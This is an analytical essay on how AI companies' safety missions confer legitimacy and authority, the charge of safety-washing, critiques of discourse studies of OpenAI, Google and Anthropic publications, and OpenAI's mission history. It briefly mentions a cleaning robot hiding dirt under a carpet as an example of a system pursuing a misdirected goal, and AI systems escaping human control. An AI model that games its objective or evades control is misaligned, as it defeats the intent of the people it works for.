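# Safety missions at AI companies: how the claim confers authority, and the charge of safety-washing

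## What a safety mission gives a company, and what safety-washing means

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Several present themselves as existing to make the technology safe. The best known of these are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing harm, which ranges from a chatbot's bad medical advice to scenarios in which a system escapes human control. A safety mission is a company's public statement that this work is its reason for existing, or a large part of that reason.

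A stated safety mission can win the trust of people who might otherwise refuse to work for the company, refuse to fund it, or oppose it. Critics say some companies gain this trust without doing the safety work. They call this safety-washing, which means presenting an organisation, product or line of research as doing more for AI safety than it does, whether or not anyone intends to deceive.

### Why a company that warns of danger needs legitimacy

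A firm that sells something hazardous usually claims that the hazard is small or under control. A frontier AI developer that warns of catastrophe can no longer make that claim. It has to explain why a private company should build the technology at all, and why this company in particular. The usual explanation is that somebody will build it anyway, so careful people should be among the first. Whether outsiders accept that explanation is a question of legitimacy, the belief among an organisation's audiences that its actions are proper and that it is entitled to take them.

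Legitimacy has practical consequences. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, reviewed about 1,300 publications and conference papers on the subject and concluded that most people deal only with organisations they regard as legitimate. They give the example of gambling: many customers who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never place a bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds. Another of their examples is nearer to AI. British Columbia decided to grant access to timber only to contractors who could show acceptable safety standards, in their subcontractors' operations as well as their own, so that proof of safety became a condition of doing business. They also cite studies in which legitimacy went with higher survival rates among Toronto non-profits and US hospitals. (Some of those studies measured legitimacy by endorsements and ties to other organisations,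 which a well-run body would tend to have anyway, so the causal claim deserves some caution.)

On this account, the main benefit of legitimacy is that an organisation can operate largely unquestioned. That freedom is very valuable to a frontier developer, because a legislature that believes the company tests its models responsibly has less reason to write testing rules, and an engineer who believes the same has less reason to quit.

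### From trust to authority

Legitimacy turns into authority when people not only tolerate a company but also defer to its judgement. Authority is power that those subject to it accept as rightful, an idea that goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) thought that people obey largely out of fear, hope of reward and self-interest, but that rulers also rely on three of what he called inner justifications. People may obey because things have always been so (tradition), because they believe in a particular leader's extraordinary gifts (charisma), or because they accept the validity of rules and the offices those rules create (legality). In an AI company, a founder has charismatic authority if staff accept his decision to release a model because they trust that he takes the danger seriously, while a board with a written power to block the release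 has legal authority.

Safety missions seem to rely on charisma, at least in a company's early years. The charismatic leader in Weber's lecture "lives for his cause", and followers who believe that about a founder are unlikely to demand a rulebook. Weber also thought charisma was unstable and tended to settle into rules. One can read a published safety policy as an attempt to turn confidence in certain people into confidence in a procedure that would outlast them.

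The analogy with politics has limits. Weber himself remarked that the direction of capitalist enterprises "follows quite different laws than those of political administration". No AI company can command the public. Its authority is narrower, in that ministers, journalists and other firms defer to it about which capabilities are dangerous and what counts as an adequate precaution.

Another difficulty is that Weber's concept describes what people believe about those in power, and people can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) contrasts this descriptive concept with normative accounts, on which power is legitimate only if someone can justify it. One normative account, by the philosopher Joseph Raz, applies fairly well to AI companies. Raz held that an authority normally justifies itself by showing that people act better on the reasons they already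 have when they follow its directives than when they rely on their own judgement. On that test, a developer deserves deference about safety only if those who defer to it end up closer to the safety they already wanted. The founders' good character would be only weak evidence of this, since sincere people can give bad directions.

Weber's three grounds fit rulers better than firms, and organisation researchers now mostly start from a different definition. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) defined legitimacy as a general perception that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within a society's norms, values and beliefs, and he divided it into three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and a frontier developer has it with a customer whose programmers work faster with its model. Moral legitimacy rests on the audience's approval of what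 the organisation does, and the developer has it with a recruit who thinks the safety mission is right. Cognitive legitimacy rests on the organisation being so familiar that nobody thinks to question it, and the developer has it with an official who cannot imagine a meeting on AI policy without the company.

A safety mission aims mostly at moral legitimacy, but each of the three kinds of legitimacy can lead to another. A company first accepted on moral grounds may still be accepted years later out of habit. Deephouse and colleagues similarly distinguish organisations that audiences have recently examined and found proper from those that audiences simply accept, and they regard passive acceptance as more secure. Suchman, a co-author, had by then also agreed to drop "desirable" from his definition of legitimacy because it invites confusion with reputation. An organisation can be popular without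 anyone having decided that it is entitled to do what it does.

### Decoupling, and what a promise has to cost

So far this is an account of belief, which may not match conduct. In the classic treatment, *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that many organisations adopt departments, policies and programmes because society expects them to, regardless of whether these help with the work. When the expected structure gets in the way of the work, an organisation could resist the expectations, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that the structure does not fit, or promise reform, but each of these would reduce its support or stability. So it tends to let the structure and the activity drift apart. This is decoupling, a gap between the formal structure an organisation displays to outsiders and what it does. An AI company would be decoupled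 if it had a safety committee with a published charter while its product managers set release dates without consulting the committee.

Meyer and Rowan describe how the gap persists. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look closely at it. Goals become vague. Hospitals "treat, not cure, patients", and try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, because a real inspection could expose the gap. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also help the gap persist, because they often find it easier to accept credentials at face value than to check them.

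They expected decoupling mainly where output is hard to appraise, and research and development units were among their own examples. AI safety looks like an extreme case. A factory that makes bad bolts finds out from its customers, whereas a company that has reduced the probability of a catastrophe from one small number to a smaller one has no obvious way of showing it, and neither does a company that has not. (Some safety work does have checkable results, of course, such as how often a model gives instructions for making a weapon.)

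Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith such structures generate are "in no way fraudulent". Staff who commit themselves publicly to an official purpose often work hard out of public view to make it true. Meyer and Rowan declined to judge whether loosely coupled organisations serve society worse overall. A safety mission with little in place to carry it out may still attract people who then build what is needed.

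One way for an outsider to judge whether a company is committed to safety is to look for costly signals, which are acts that provide credible evidence of a commitment because they would be too expensive for a company without it. As an invented example, suppose that public trust is worth 10 units to any AI company. Publishing a list of principles costs any company 1 unit, so careful and careless companies both publish one, and the list doesn't help an outsider tell them apart. Now suppose a company can give an outside body the legal power to stop a release. A careful company expects few stops and estimates the cost at 6 units, while a careless one expects many and estimates it at 20. Only the careful company gains by handing over this power, so doing so is evidence that it is careful. In general, an act can separate the two kinds of company this way only if the value of the trust is between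 what the act costs a committed company and what it costs an uncommitted one.

Expense alone does not meet that condition. A large safety team is expensive, but if its research also makes the product more reliable, a company with no interest in safety might profit from hiring the same team.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Environmentalists used the term "greenwashing" for easily made claims long before people worried about AI companies. It means misleadingly presenting a company or its products as better for the environment than they are. Jay Westerveld, who coined the term, concluded that the real objective was often increased profit.

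In AI, the first "washing" term to catch on was ethics washing, the use of ethics principles, boards or language as a substitute for binding limits on conduct. In one much-discussed case, the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" on 8 April 2019, after a group of 52 experts had spent nine months drafting them. The philosopher Metzinger, a member of the group, called the result ethical white-washing in *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He objected that the drafters had meant to include red lines, uses of AI that Europe would rule out whatever the benefits, but both that expression and the word "non-negotiable" had disappeared from the final text. The document instead had "concerns" and "tensions" for developers to weigh and record. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, industry representatives pushed for the deletion, and 23 of the 52 experts came from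 companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, not counting lobbying associations.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had worked with Metzinger on draft passages that were later dropped, shared the disappointment. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, endorsed Metzinger's charge that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time. If that is right, ethics washing does harm mainly by delaying legislation, and less through the weakness of the document itself. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, a set of slides shown some weeks before the guidelines came out, raised the related worry of "ethics shopping", a European advisory group's term for moving AI work to regions with lower ethical standards.

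Metzinger still thought the guidelines had value. In extracts reprinted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called them a compromise of which he was not proud, but also the best text in the world on the subject, since neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. People who write about ethics washing use the term "ethics bashing" for the cruder view that all such documents are worthless or a cover-up. A critic who treats every published principle as a trick gives up the chance to hold the company to what it published.

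"Safety" replaced "ethics" as attention moved to more powerful systems. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong (a web forum where people have long discussed catastrophic risk from AI), proposed the word on the grounds that things with names are easier to notice and avoid. The word may be older, since one reader replied that it was already common in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly on Twitter and perhaps Slack, where a search would not easily find it. A 2024 paper on safety benchmarks used the word in its title.

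The post opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California that belongs to the oil company Chevron. According to the post, Chevron spends little on maintaining the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post's author notes in a footnote that the spending claim comes from a single book critical of Chevron, but confirmed that the preserve and the advertisements exist. The next example is the cards in hotel bathrooms that ask guests to reuse their towels. The author guesses that the cards do slightly more good than harm, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care.

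So washing can do some good, and it need not be deliberate. The preserve presumably helps the butterflies, but it is greenwashing because the advertisements leave an impression that two acres don't justify. A towel card from a sincere hotel manager is also greenwashing if guests come away thinking that the hotel has dealt with its effect on the environment.

*Beware safety-washing*, a January 2023 post, added to the list of techniques. A company might choose whichever conception of safety is most convenient for it, or start a safety team, feature it in the press and give it little power. It might also use "safety" to mean that its chatbot is polite and unbiased. The post warned that terms lose their meaning, people join or fund projects they would have avoided had they known more, a false sense of progress crowds out other preparation, and companies have less reason to do safety work if they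 can get credit just by claiming to do it. This last effect matters most for the question of authority because it also reaches careful companies, whose safety work earns them no extra credit if audiences cannot tell it from mere claims.

### Two groups of critics who use the same word

Critics accuse AI companies of safety-washing for different reasons. Some think catastrophe is a real possibility and that the companies are doing too little about it. Others object to the talk of catastrophe because they think it draws attention away from harms that AI systems already cause.

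The post *Safetywashing* shares the concerns of the critics who focus on catastrophe. Its one AI example is a start-up that planned to train models to operate every API (the interfaces through which one program controls another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As the post reconstructs the company's argument, the work would collect feedback about what people want from AI systems. *Safetywashing* guesses that the project made dangerous AI harder to prevent, but acknowledges that this guess is based only on the company's website copy, not on conversations with anyone there. This is thin evidence against one firm, but it illustrates well the suspicion that companies put a safety label on ordinary work to make AI more capable.

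AlgoSoc's *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an opinion piece built around the views of Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, argues at length that concentrating on future superintelligence draws attention away from well-documented present harms and human rights violations. The piece responded to the meeting of governments and technology companies at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Part of its complaint was that world leaders had given legitimacy, in the sense above, to the companies' agenda.

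Dobbe's other argument is more technical and does not depend on concerns about superintelligence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as a property of a whole system in use, including its operators and surroundings. AI companies mostly work on the model, training it to give more acceptable and reliable answers, but more reliable software is not necessarily safer. If a model can do almost anything, nobody can specify what it should not do. Dobbe therefore called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron and expected certification to fail, citing the Peanut Corporation of America as a warning. That company operated under a certification scheme, but its chief executive had staff retest contaminated peanuts until a negative result came back, and nine people died. The case shows how a firm can game a test, but it is not evidence that any AI company has done so.

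Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, accuses Anthropic of safety-washing. She argues that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current products, including ordinary chatbot errors. People have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. Cybersecurity researchers say people have also used it to steal Mexican government data. Khlaaf called one of the company's announcements a strategic move to show that it was "open for business", and said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. Misuse of Claude does not establish her claim about Anthropic's motive, because criminals also misuse products whose makers tried hard to prevent it.

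The two groups are sometimes allies against a particular company, but they make different kinds of complaint. Deephouse and colleagues draw on earlier research to distinguish performance challenges, where critics accept an organisation's purpose but deny that it delivers, from value challenges, where they dispute the purpose. Critics concerned with catastrophe bring a performance challenge. Critics of present harms mostly bring a value challenge, which better performance on the original mission won't answer. If a company moved ten researchers from catastrophic risk to bias in hiring software, a critic like Khlaaf might count this as its first real safety work. *Beware safety-washing* lists talking about "safety" when one means unbiased AI as a technique of washing, so on its view the company could be safety-washing if it called the new work safety.

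Defenders of the companies reply to both that research on catastrophic risk would be an odd and expensive way to buy goodwill, because most people find the subject strange. A company that wanted only to be liked could get far more approval per dollar by funding schools or publishing reports on fairness. On this argument, choosing such a strange subject is a costly signal that the company's concern is sincere.

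This reply has some merit, but its force depends on the audience. Many talented machine-learning researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, and a safety team may be a cheap way to recruit them. A message that repels the general public can still attract this small and valuable group. The reply also addresses only whether a company is sincere. A company could make real sacrifices for its research out of conviction, and the research might still not work.

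### Judging motive and effect apart

Arguments about safety-washing tend to confuse what a company intends with what it achieves. For example, a developer might announce that before every release it will test whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon. The test could catch a dangerous model or miss one, whether the managers are sincere or mainly want the publicity.

| | The test catches the danger | The test misses the danger |
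|---|---|---|
| **The managers mean it** | The company delays the release and fixes the model. | The company releases a dangerous model in good conscience. |
| **The managers want publicity** | The company fixes the model to avoid a scandal, and the public is safer anyway. | The company releases a dangerous model and keeps the good press. |

All four companies look alike on the day of the announcement. For anyone the weapon might harm, all that matters is whether the test works, so a cynical company with a working test is much better than a sincere one with a broken test. A company's motive helps predict what it will do later. If the test starts to cost money, say because a competitor is about to release first, managers who wanted publicity will probably drop it, while those who meant it may not.

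The table does not support inferring bad motives from bad results, as some critics do, or good results from good motives, as some defenders do. Safety-washing here means claiming more than a company's safety work achieves, whatever the motive. The sincere managers with the broken test are therefore safety-washing if they tell the public that their models are safe, while the cynics with the working test are not, as long as they claim no more than the test shows.

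Readers can ask four questions about any company with a safety mission. What did the company claim? Who accepted the claim and gave the company trust, money or freedom because of it? Who outside the company could check it? And what happened when acting on it began to hurt the business? The last answer is usually the most informative, because until that point a committed company and an uncommitted one have little reason to behave differently.

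The hotel claims on its towel card that reusing towels helps the environment, and guests accept the claim and hang up their towels. They cannot check it, because only the hotel sees its water and laundry bills. Every reused towel also saves the hotel money, so the card gives no evidence of what the hotel would do if protecting the environment cost it money.

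## How the companies describe their own authority: two studies of their documents

Two academic teams have systematically studied what AI companies publish about safety. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, closely read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in nearly ten years of OpenAI's writing. Both teams concluded that the companies' talk about safety helps them claim authority over AI. Their quotations and counts are useful, but some of their conclusions go further than this evidence supports.

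### Reading 75 documents closely

De and colleagues chose the three companies because their chatbots had large market shares. They used Google to search each company's website for seven words (harm, trust, safety, transparency, accountability, mitigation and responsibility) and took the top 25 results for each company. They finished collecting the documents by July 2025. Of the 75 documents, 38 were blog-style updates on subjects such as new policies and committees, 28 were opinion pieces, and nine were help pages or research.

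Their method was critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording makes a particular arrangement of power look normal. The analyst looks at who acts in the sentences, what the comparisons imply and what the writer leaves out. As an invented example, a company could write "We will compensate anyone our chatbot harms" or "Keeping AI safe is a responsibility we all share." Both sound responsible, but only the first commits the company to paying for harm.

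De and colleagues first labelled what each document discussed, with codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". They then labelled how the writers made their case, with codes such as "Metaphors" and "Cautious Innovation". Finally, they compared the patterns across the documents and considered omissions and other possible interpretations. Two of the researchers developed the codes together on samples, and one of them then coded the whole set.

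De and colleagues found that the companies claim authority on the basis of expertise, ethical purpose and the standing of named people. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, a statement of its principles, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest, and humanity would have difficulty enforcing one in court. When OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, it named the members and advisers, who, they note, included former national security officials. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the four board members on the committee. Anthropic similarly publicised the appointment of Richard Fontaine, who runs a Washington think tank, to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body it describes as independent. Naming these people lets readers check their credentials but doesn't show how often the companies took their advice.

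Google argued more directly for leaving matters to companies. It said that self-regulation, and rules that companies write with governments, were nearly always the "most effective practical way" to deal with problems caused by AI.

The companies were much vaguer about who answers for harm. De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, which is about preventing future harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify past harm. The companies spread responsibility widely. Google assigned some to governments and civil society, and some to users, who were expected not to trust a system more than it deserved. OpenAI wanted policymakers to work with AI companies, and Anthropic invited researchers and other firms to help. De and colleagues found little about accountability. Google was most specific when it advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, the rules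 on who pays for damage, until thorough research had shown that existing law fails. One defence of this position is that ordinary contract and negligence law already covers AI. Still, Google called safety a collective effort while urging caution about new rules on who pays when that effort fails.

Several parties can be highly responsible for the same harm, so a company that says so is being evasive only if it uses the others to avoid acknowledging its own share. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), researchers asked a panel of experts how responsible specialised AI developers are for various risks. The panel rated the developers' responsibility as "primary" for weapons and cyberattacks, false information, security vulnerabilities and unreliable systems, and as "high" for others such as discrimination and fraud. It also rated the responsibility of organisations that deploy AI systems as "high" for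 toxic content.

The companies welcomed regulation, within limits. Anthropic wanted rules to be "as surgical as possible", because it thought burdensome rules would discredit the ones needed to prevent a catastrophe. De and colleagues treat this as an attempt to minimise outside constraint. The wording alone doesn't show whether they are right, since a company could ask for narrow rules because it wanted weak ones or because it wanted effective ones. Specific proposals are more informative. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic proposed a legal duty to publish safety policies like its own, partly so that developers could not withdraw them later. This would bind Anthropic in future but require little change at first, because it had already published such a policy. OpenAI made a broader request after both research teams had finished collecting documents. Its head of global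 affairs wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company wanted Congress to set mandatory national safety requirements.

Anthropic compared the testing of AI models to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. Google discussed genetic engineering, in vitro fertilisation and space exploration. De and colleagues think these analogies present AI as vast and hard to control, and the companies as the experts who can manage it. But critics of the companies can use the same analogies. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers need permission from a public regulator, so a reader who takes the comparison seriously may well want the same rule for AI companies. Google also explained misdirected goals with the example of a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet. De and colleagues read this as a way of legitimising the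 company's safety procedures, but most people would probably take it as a decent explanation of an engineering problem.

De and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that the companies describe safety as a process that continues after release. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, but that there was a limit to what it could learn in a laboratory. This is very likely true, but it also gives the company an excuse in advance. If harm follows, an outsider can't easily tell whether the harm was unforeseeable or OpenAI didn't look hard enough.

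### When a concession counts as a claim

A difficulty with this kind of reading is that almost any sentence can support it. Google wrote that it would be undemocratic to let companies alone set the standards for some contentious uses of AI. Google appears to be giving up authority here, but De and colleagues conclude that it strengthened its authority over routine cases by treating the contentious ones as exceptional. They may be right, but it is hard to think of anything Google could have written about governance that they would have read as giving up authority.

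*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and Amodei's about 10,000, but Barkett finds the same four moves in both. First, each author distances himself from hype and then makes sweeping predictions. Second, he presents advanced AI as the next stage of human progress. Third, he mentions risks but quickly returns to the benefits. Fourth, he describes a future that seems to require companies like his, without discussing investors or competitors. This study has the same difficulty, because its evidence that Altman makes the first move is his brief admission that the technology brings very complex challenges, which could just as easily count as the third.

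Barkett considers the reply that Amodei was only hedging, as careful writers do, and answers that real hedging narrows the claims that follow, whereas Amodei's did not. This is a fair test. But Barkett also says that Amodei sets out five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and calls this "a real analytical effort". Those limits seem to narrow Amodei's claims at least somewhat.

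Barkett also infers that the pattern comes at least partly from the position the two companies share, since rivals have reasons to sound different from each other. Similar essays by people in other positions, such as a university scientist or a solar panel manufacturer, would help test this. If the same pattern appears in those essays, it is probably common to optimistic writing about technology in general.

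De and colleagues say openly that they draw on feminist scholarship that treats inclusion, equitable access and accountability as parts of safety. By that definition, a company that worked only on preventing its models from helping to build weapons would fall short, however well it did. De and colleagues also warn fellow researchers against legitimising the companies' framing. They acknowledge that their reading is interpretive and does not generalise, and that it covers only what three companies publish about themselves. The sample is also odd, because Google's search results determined which documents it included, even Google's own, and most of the Google passages in the paper come from just two documents.

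The bigger gap is that neither study tested how readers respond to the companies' claims. De and colleagues use Weber's concept of authority, which requires that other people accept the power in question, but they did not ask any official, user or employee whether a page on a company's website had changed their mind. They suggest surveys and interviews to find out, and Barkett also leaves the question to later work.

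### Counting the words

Wilfley and colleagues studied how OpenAI's vocabulary had changed. They collected 424 articles from the News and Research sections of its website, covering December 2015 to July 2025. They also searched 180 research publications and selected for closer study 30 that used some form of the word "ethics". They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safety" and "safely", by hand and used software to count each group by year.

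Only 16 of the 424 web articles (3.8%) contained "ethics", "ethical" or a similar word, and 11 of those used it once. The article with the most uses announced a new chief compliance officer, and the word appeared only because he had been Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer at Uber. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them contained any of these words in the text.

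The table gives some of the yearly counts for the website. "Alignment" is the field's term for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The last row totals the counts for all nine words or phrases in Wilfley and colleagues' main table.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safety | 121 | 27 | 24 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
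| risk | 19 | 9 | 12 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| alignment | 5 | 4 | 4 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| ethics | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| all nine | 192 | 55 | 62 | 195 | 850 | 1,357 | 675 |

Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust these counts for the number or length of the articles published each year, so every count would double if OpenAI doubled its output without changing what it wrote about. Such an adjustment made a difference in *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of other companies. The number of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share of all the reports examined rose only about 15-fold, because the researchers had more reports for the later years.

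Wilfley and colleagues do not give the number of web articles for each year, but the counts of the other terms are a rough substitute. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose almost elevenfold from 2022 to 2024, while mentions of all nine terms rose about sevenfold. So most of the increase probably comes from OpenAI writing more about policy and risk generally. "Safe" and its variants rose from 33% of all mentions in 2022 to 51% in 2024, which was still below their 63% share in 2019.

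The 2019 figure is explained by OpenAI's release that year of Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training AI systems, because the program counted the name. Similarly, "policy" appears 143 times in 2017, mostly because researchers who train systems by trial and error use the word for the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Wilfley and colleagues point out both problems, but there could be others.

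The "ethics" row has an inconsistency they do not mention. It totals 16 over the whole period, the same as the number of articles containing the word. But the word appears once in 11 of those articles and two or three times in the other five, which makes at least 21 mentions. The row may count articles while the other rows count mentions. Correcting this would not change the overall picture, because "safe" and its variants appear 1,688 times.

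Wilfley and colleagues' table has no mentions of the word by OpenAI before 2019 and the most in 2024, which does not support their claim that OpenAI increasingly omits ethics vocabulary. OpenAI never used the word much on its website.

Ethics words were more common in the research publications, 17.2% of which contained one. Wilfley and colleagues suggest this is because academic readers and outside co-authors expect papers to discuss ethics. This is plausible, since two of the three publications that used the word most had outside co-authors. But research papers are also usually much longer than web announcements, so they are more likely to contain any given word.

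Wilfley and colleagues conclude that they have identified significant ethics washing, but this does not follow from their counts. A company that barely uses the language of ethics is an odd example of ethics washing. Finding out whether OpenAI does something similar with the word "safety" would require comparing its words with its conduct, which Wilfley and colleagues recommend that future researchers do.

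### What the word "safety" covers

The ordinary explanation for these findings is that companies write about safety because they work on it. In one document De and colleagues collected, OpenAI wrote that more than a hundred million users relied on its safety teams. A company with that many users has far more harm to prevent and explain than the research laboratory OpenAI used to be, and would publish more about safety even if nobody there cared about its image. From 2022 to 2023, the number of news articles OpenAI tagged "Safety" rose from two to 13, and mentions of the safety words rose sixfold.

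The companies may also use "safety" for subjects that academics call ethics. *Brainrot* (2026) maps the safety concerns that makers of generative AI have prioritised, and finds that discrimination and hate speech have always been among the main ones. This is in tension with Wilfley and colleagues' view that OpenAI's vocabulary pushes questions of justice aside. Their count of the word "ethics" would miss an OpenAI page on hate speech that didn't use the word. However, the mapping covers only what companies prioritise, not whether they have dealt with the problems.

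Across the field, AI safety research is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 safety papers and found that 72% were about three subjects: the inner workings of models, attacks that test models for weaknesses, and training models to behave as intended. Only about 1% studied people. The papers barely addressed the catastrophic risks that the field cites when it makes its case to the public. So a company can truthfully write that it does a great deal of safety research, and a reader can still get the wrong idea of what that research is about.

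Few other studies can be compared with these results, since large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still a small field, as *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes. But *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), a study of company filings, suggests how to improve on plain word counts. It separates passages about the operational use of AI from more general talk. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, AI passages rose from about 29 to 176 per 100 filings, while the operational share fell from about 26% to 13%. Operational passages still roughly tripled, so the companies had more to report, but general talk grew faster. A similar analysis of OpenAI's safety pages would be more informative than a count of the word "safe".

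Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed voluntarily between 2023 and 2026 with what the law made them publish. It gives the companies more credit than De and colleagues do, calling them "surprisingly diligent" in mapping risks. But it criticizes them for leaving risks that are hard to measure, such as harmful manipulation, out of most of the policies they design for themselves, when those risks tend to appear where the law requires disclosure. (The author built the paper on a draft by Fable 5, one of Anthropic's own models, then spent three days rewriting it without the model.) This comparison doesn't reveal motives either, but it comes closer than a word count, because the company and the risk stay the same while the legal duty changes.

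### Does making AI safe require building it?

De and colleagues single out one sentence from OpenAI's Charter as a claim to authority. In it, OpenAI wrote that to deal effectively with the impact of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough. By AGI, OpenAI means systems that work largely on their own and do most paid work better than people. The sentence deserves a closer look than De and colleagues give it, because much of the case for a safety-minded AI company depends on it.

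OpenAI gave no reasons for this in the Charter. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the fullest defence, with four reasons. First, some of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, so researchers could not study them properly in weaker ones. Second, some safety techniques work only on large models. Constitutional AI, for example, requires a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, and a weak model would criticise them poorly. Third, researchers need to see how techniques change as models grow. Fourth, Anthropic expected that if large models turned out to be very dangerous, researchers could demonstrate this only by using them.

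In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI reported that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is weak evidence because OpenAI had every reason to put its safety researchers on those models. Their best work would probably have involved those models anyway.

Anthropic's four reasons are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for a safety-minded company to build them. A developer could satisfy all four by opening its models to university or government researchers. Anthropic answers that research isn't enough, and that somebody has to build an organisation that knows how to put the results into real systems quickly. This argument has some merit, since outside researchers can't make a company adopt a technique. They also need the developer's permission to use its models, which it can withdraw.

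Anthropic's early history shows that a company can do the research without immediately selling the product. It trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It began releasing Claude after the gap with the best public models had narrowed. But someone has to pay for ever larger models, and staying close to the frontier can become a goal in itself. *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety written from inside Anthropic, treats a shortage of computing power or a botched training run as a threat to the company's safety work. If a company accepts this, almost anything that makes its models more capable also counts as helping safety, so the mission is of little use in deciding when to stop.

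OpenAI's sentence is about AGI's effects on society, so the company presumably had influence in mind as well as research. Governments consult a company with a leading model, and the company can show its rivals that a precaution is affordable. An advocacy group would find both harder. But each additional competitor may hurry the others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that racing endangers responsible AI development, using OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI had worried in the Charter about a race that left no time for precautions, and Anthropic had written that it must try to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

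Whether a careful company helps by joining depends on how these effects compare. As an invented example, suppose that without the company, AGI would arrive in ten years and researchers would do one unit of useful safety work a year, ten in total. Joining raises the rate to 1.3 units a year, but the extra competition makes AGI arrive sooner. If it arrives in eight years, researchers complete 10.4 units and the company has helped. If it arrives in seven, they complete only 9.1, less than they would have without the company. The break-even point is about 7.7 years.

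Nobody knows the real numbers. The company can also reply that if it stayed out, someone less careful would take its place, so its joining hardly speeds anything up. This may be true of each company individually, but if every company reasons this way, they can all join and together bring AGI forward by years.

The value of the argument also depends on how hard it is to make AI safe, and Anthropic considered three possibilities. If existing techniques are nearly sufficient, what Anthropic does matters much less. If the problem is hard but solvable, research at the frontier could do a lot of good. If the problem is essentially unsolvable, Anthropic thought its role would be to provide evidence of this and raise the alarm, so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous systems. It added that the most pessimistic cases might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems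 exist. Then a company that had followed the argument would already have helped build those systems before it had evidence that they should not be built.

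## OpenAI: the founding mission and its rewordings, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity, and its founders wrote its mission for an organisation that would not have to earn money. But staying at the cutting edge of AI costs far more than donors usually give. As OpenAI came to depend on investors, it changed both the wording of its mission and its legal structure.

### The founding promises

OpenAI's founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its stated goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in whichever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). The founders argued that researchers without financial obligations could concentrate better on doing good.

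The founders also wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the announcement reprinted in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy of the announcement now on OpenAI's website has "as possible" without "safely". The edit may only have been meant to tidy an awkward phrase, but it removed the sentence's only limit on sharing.

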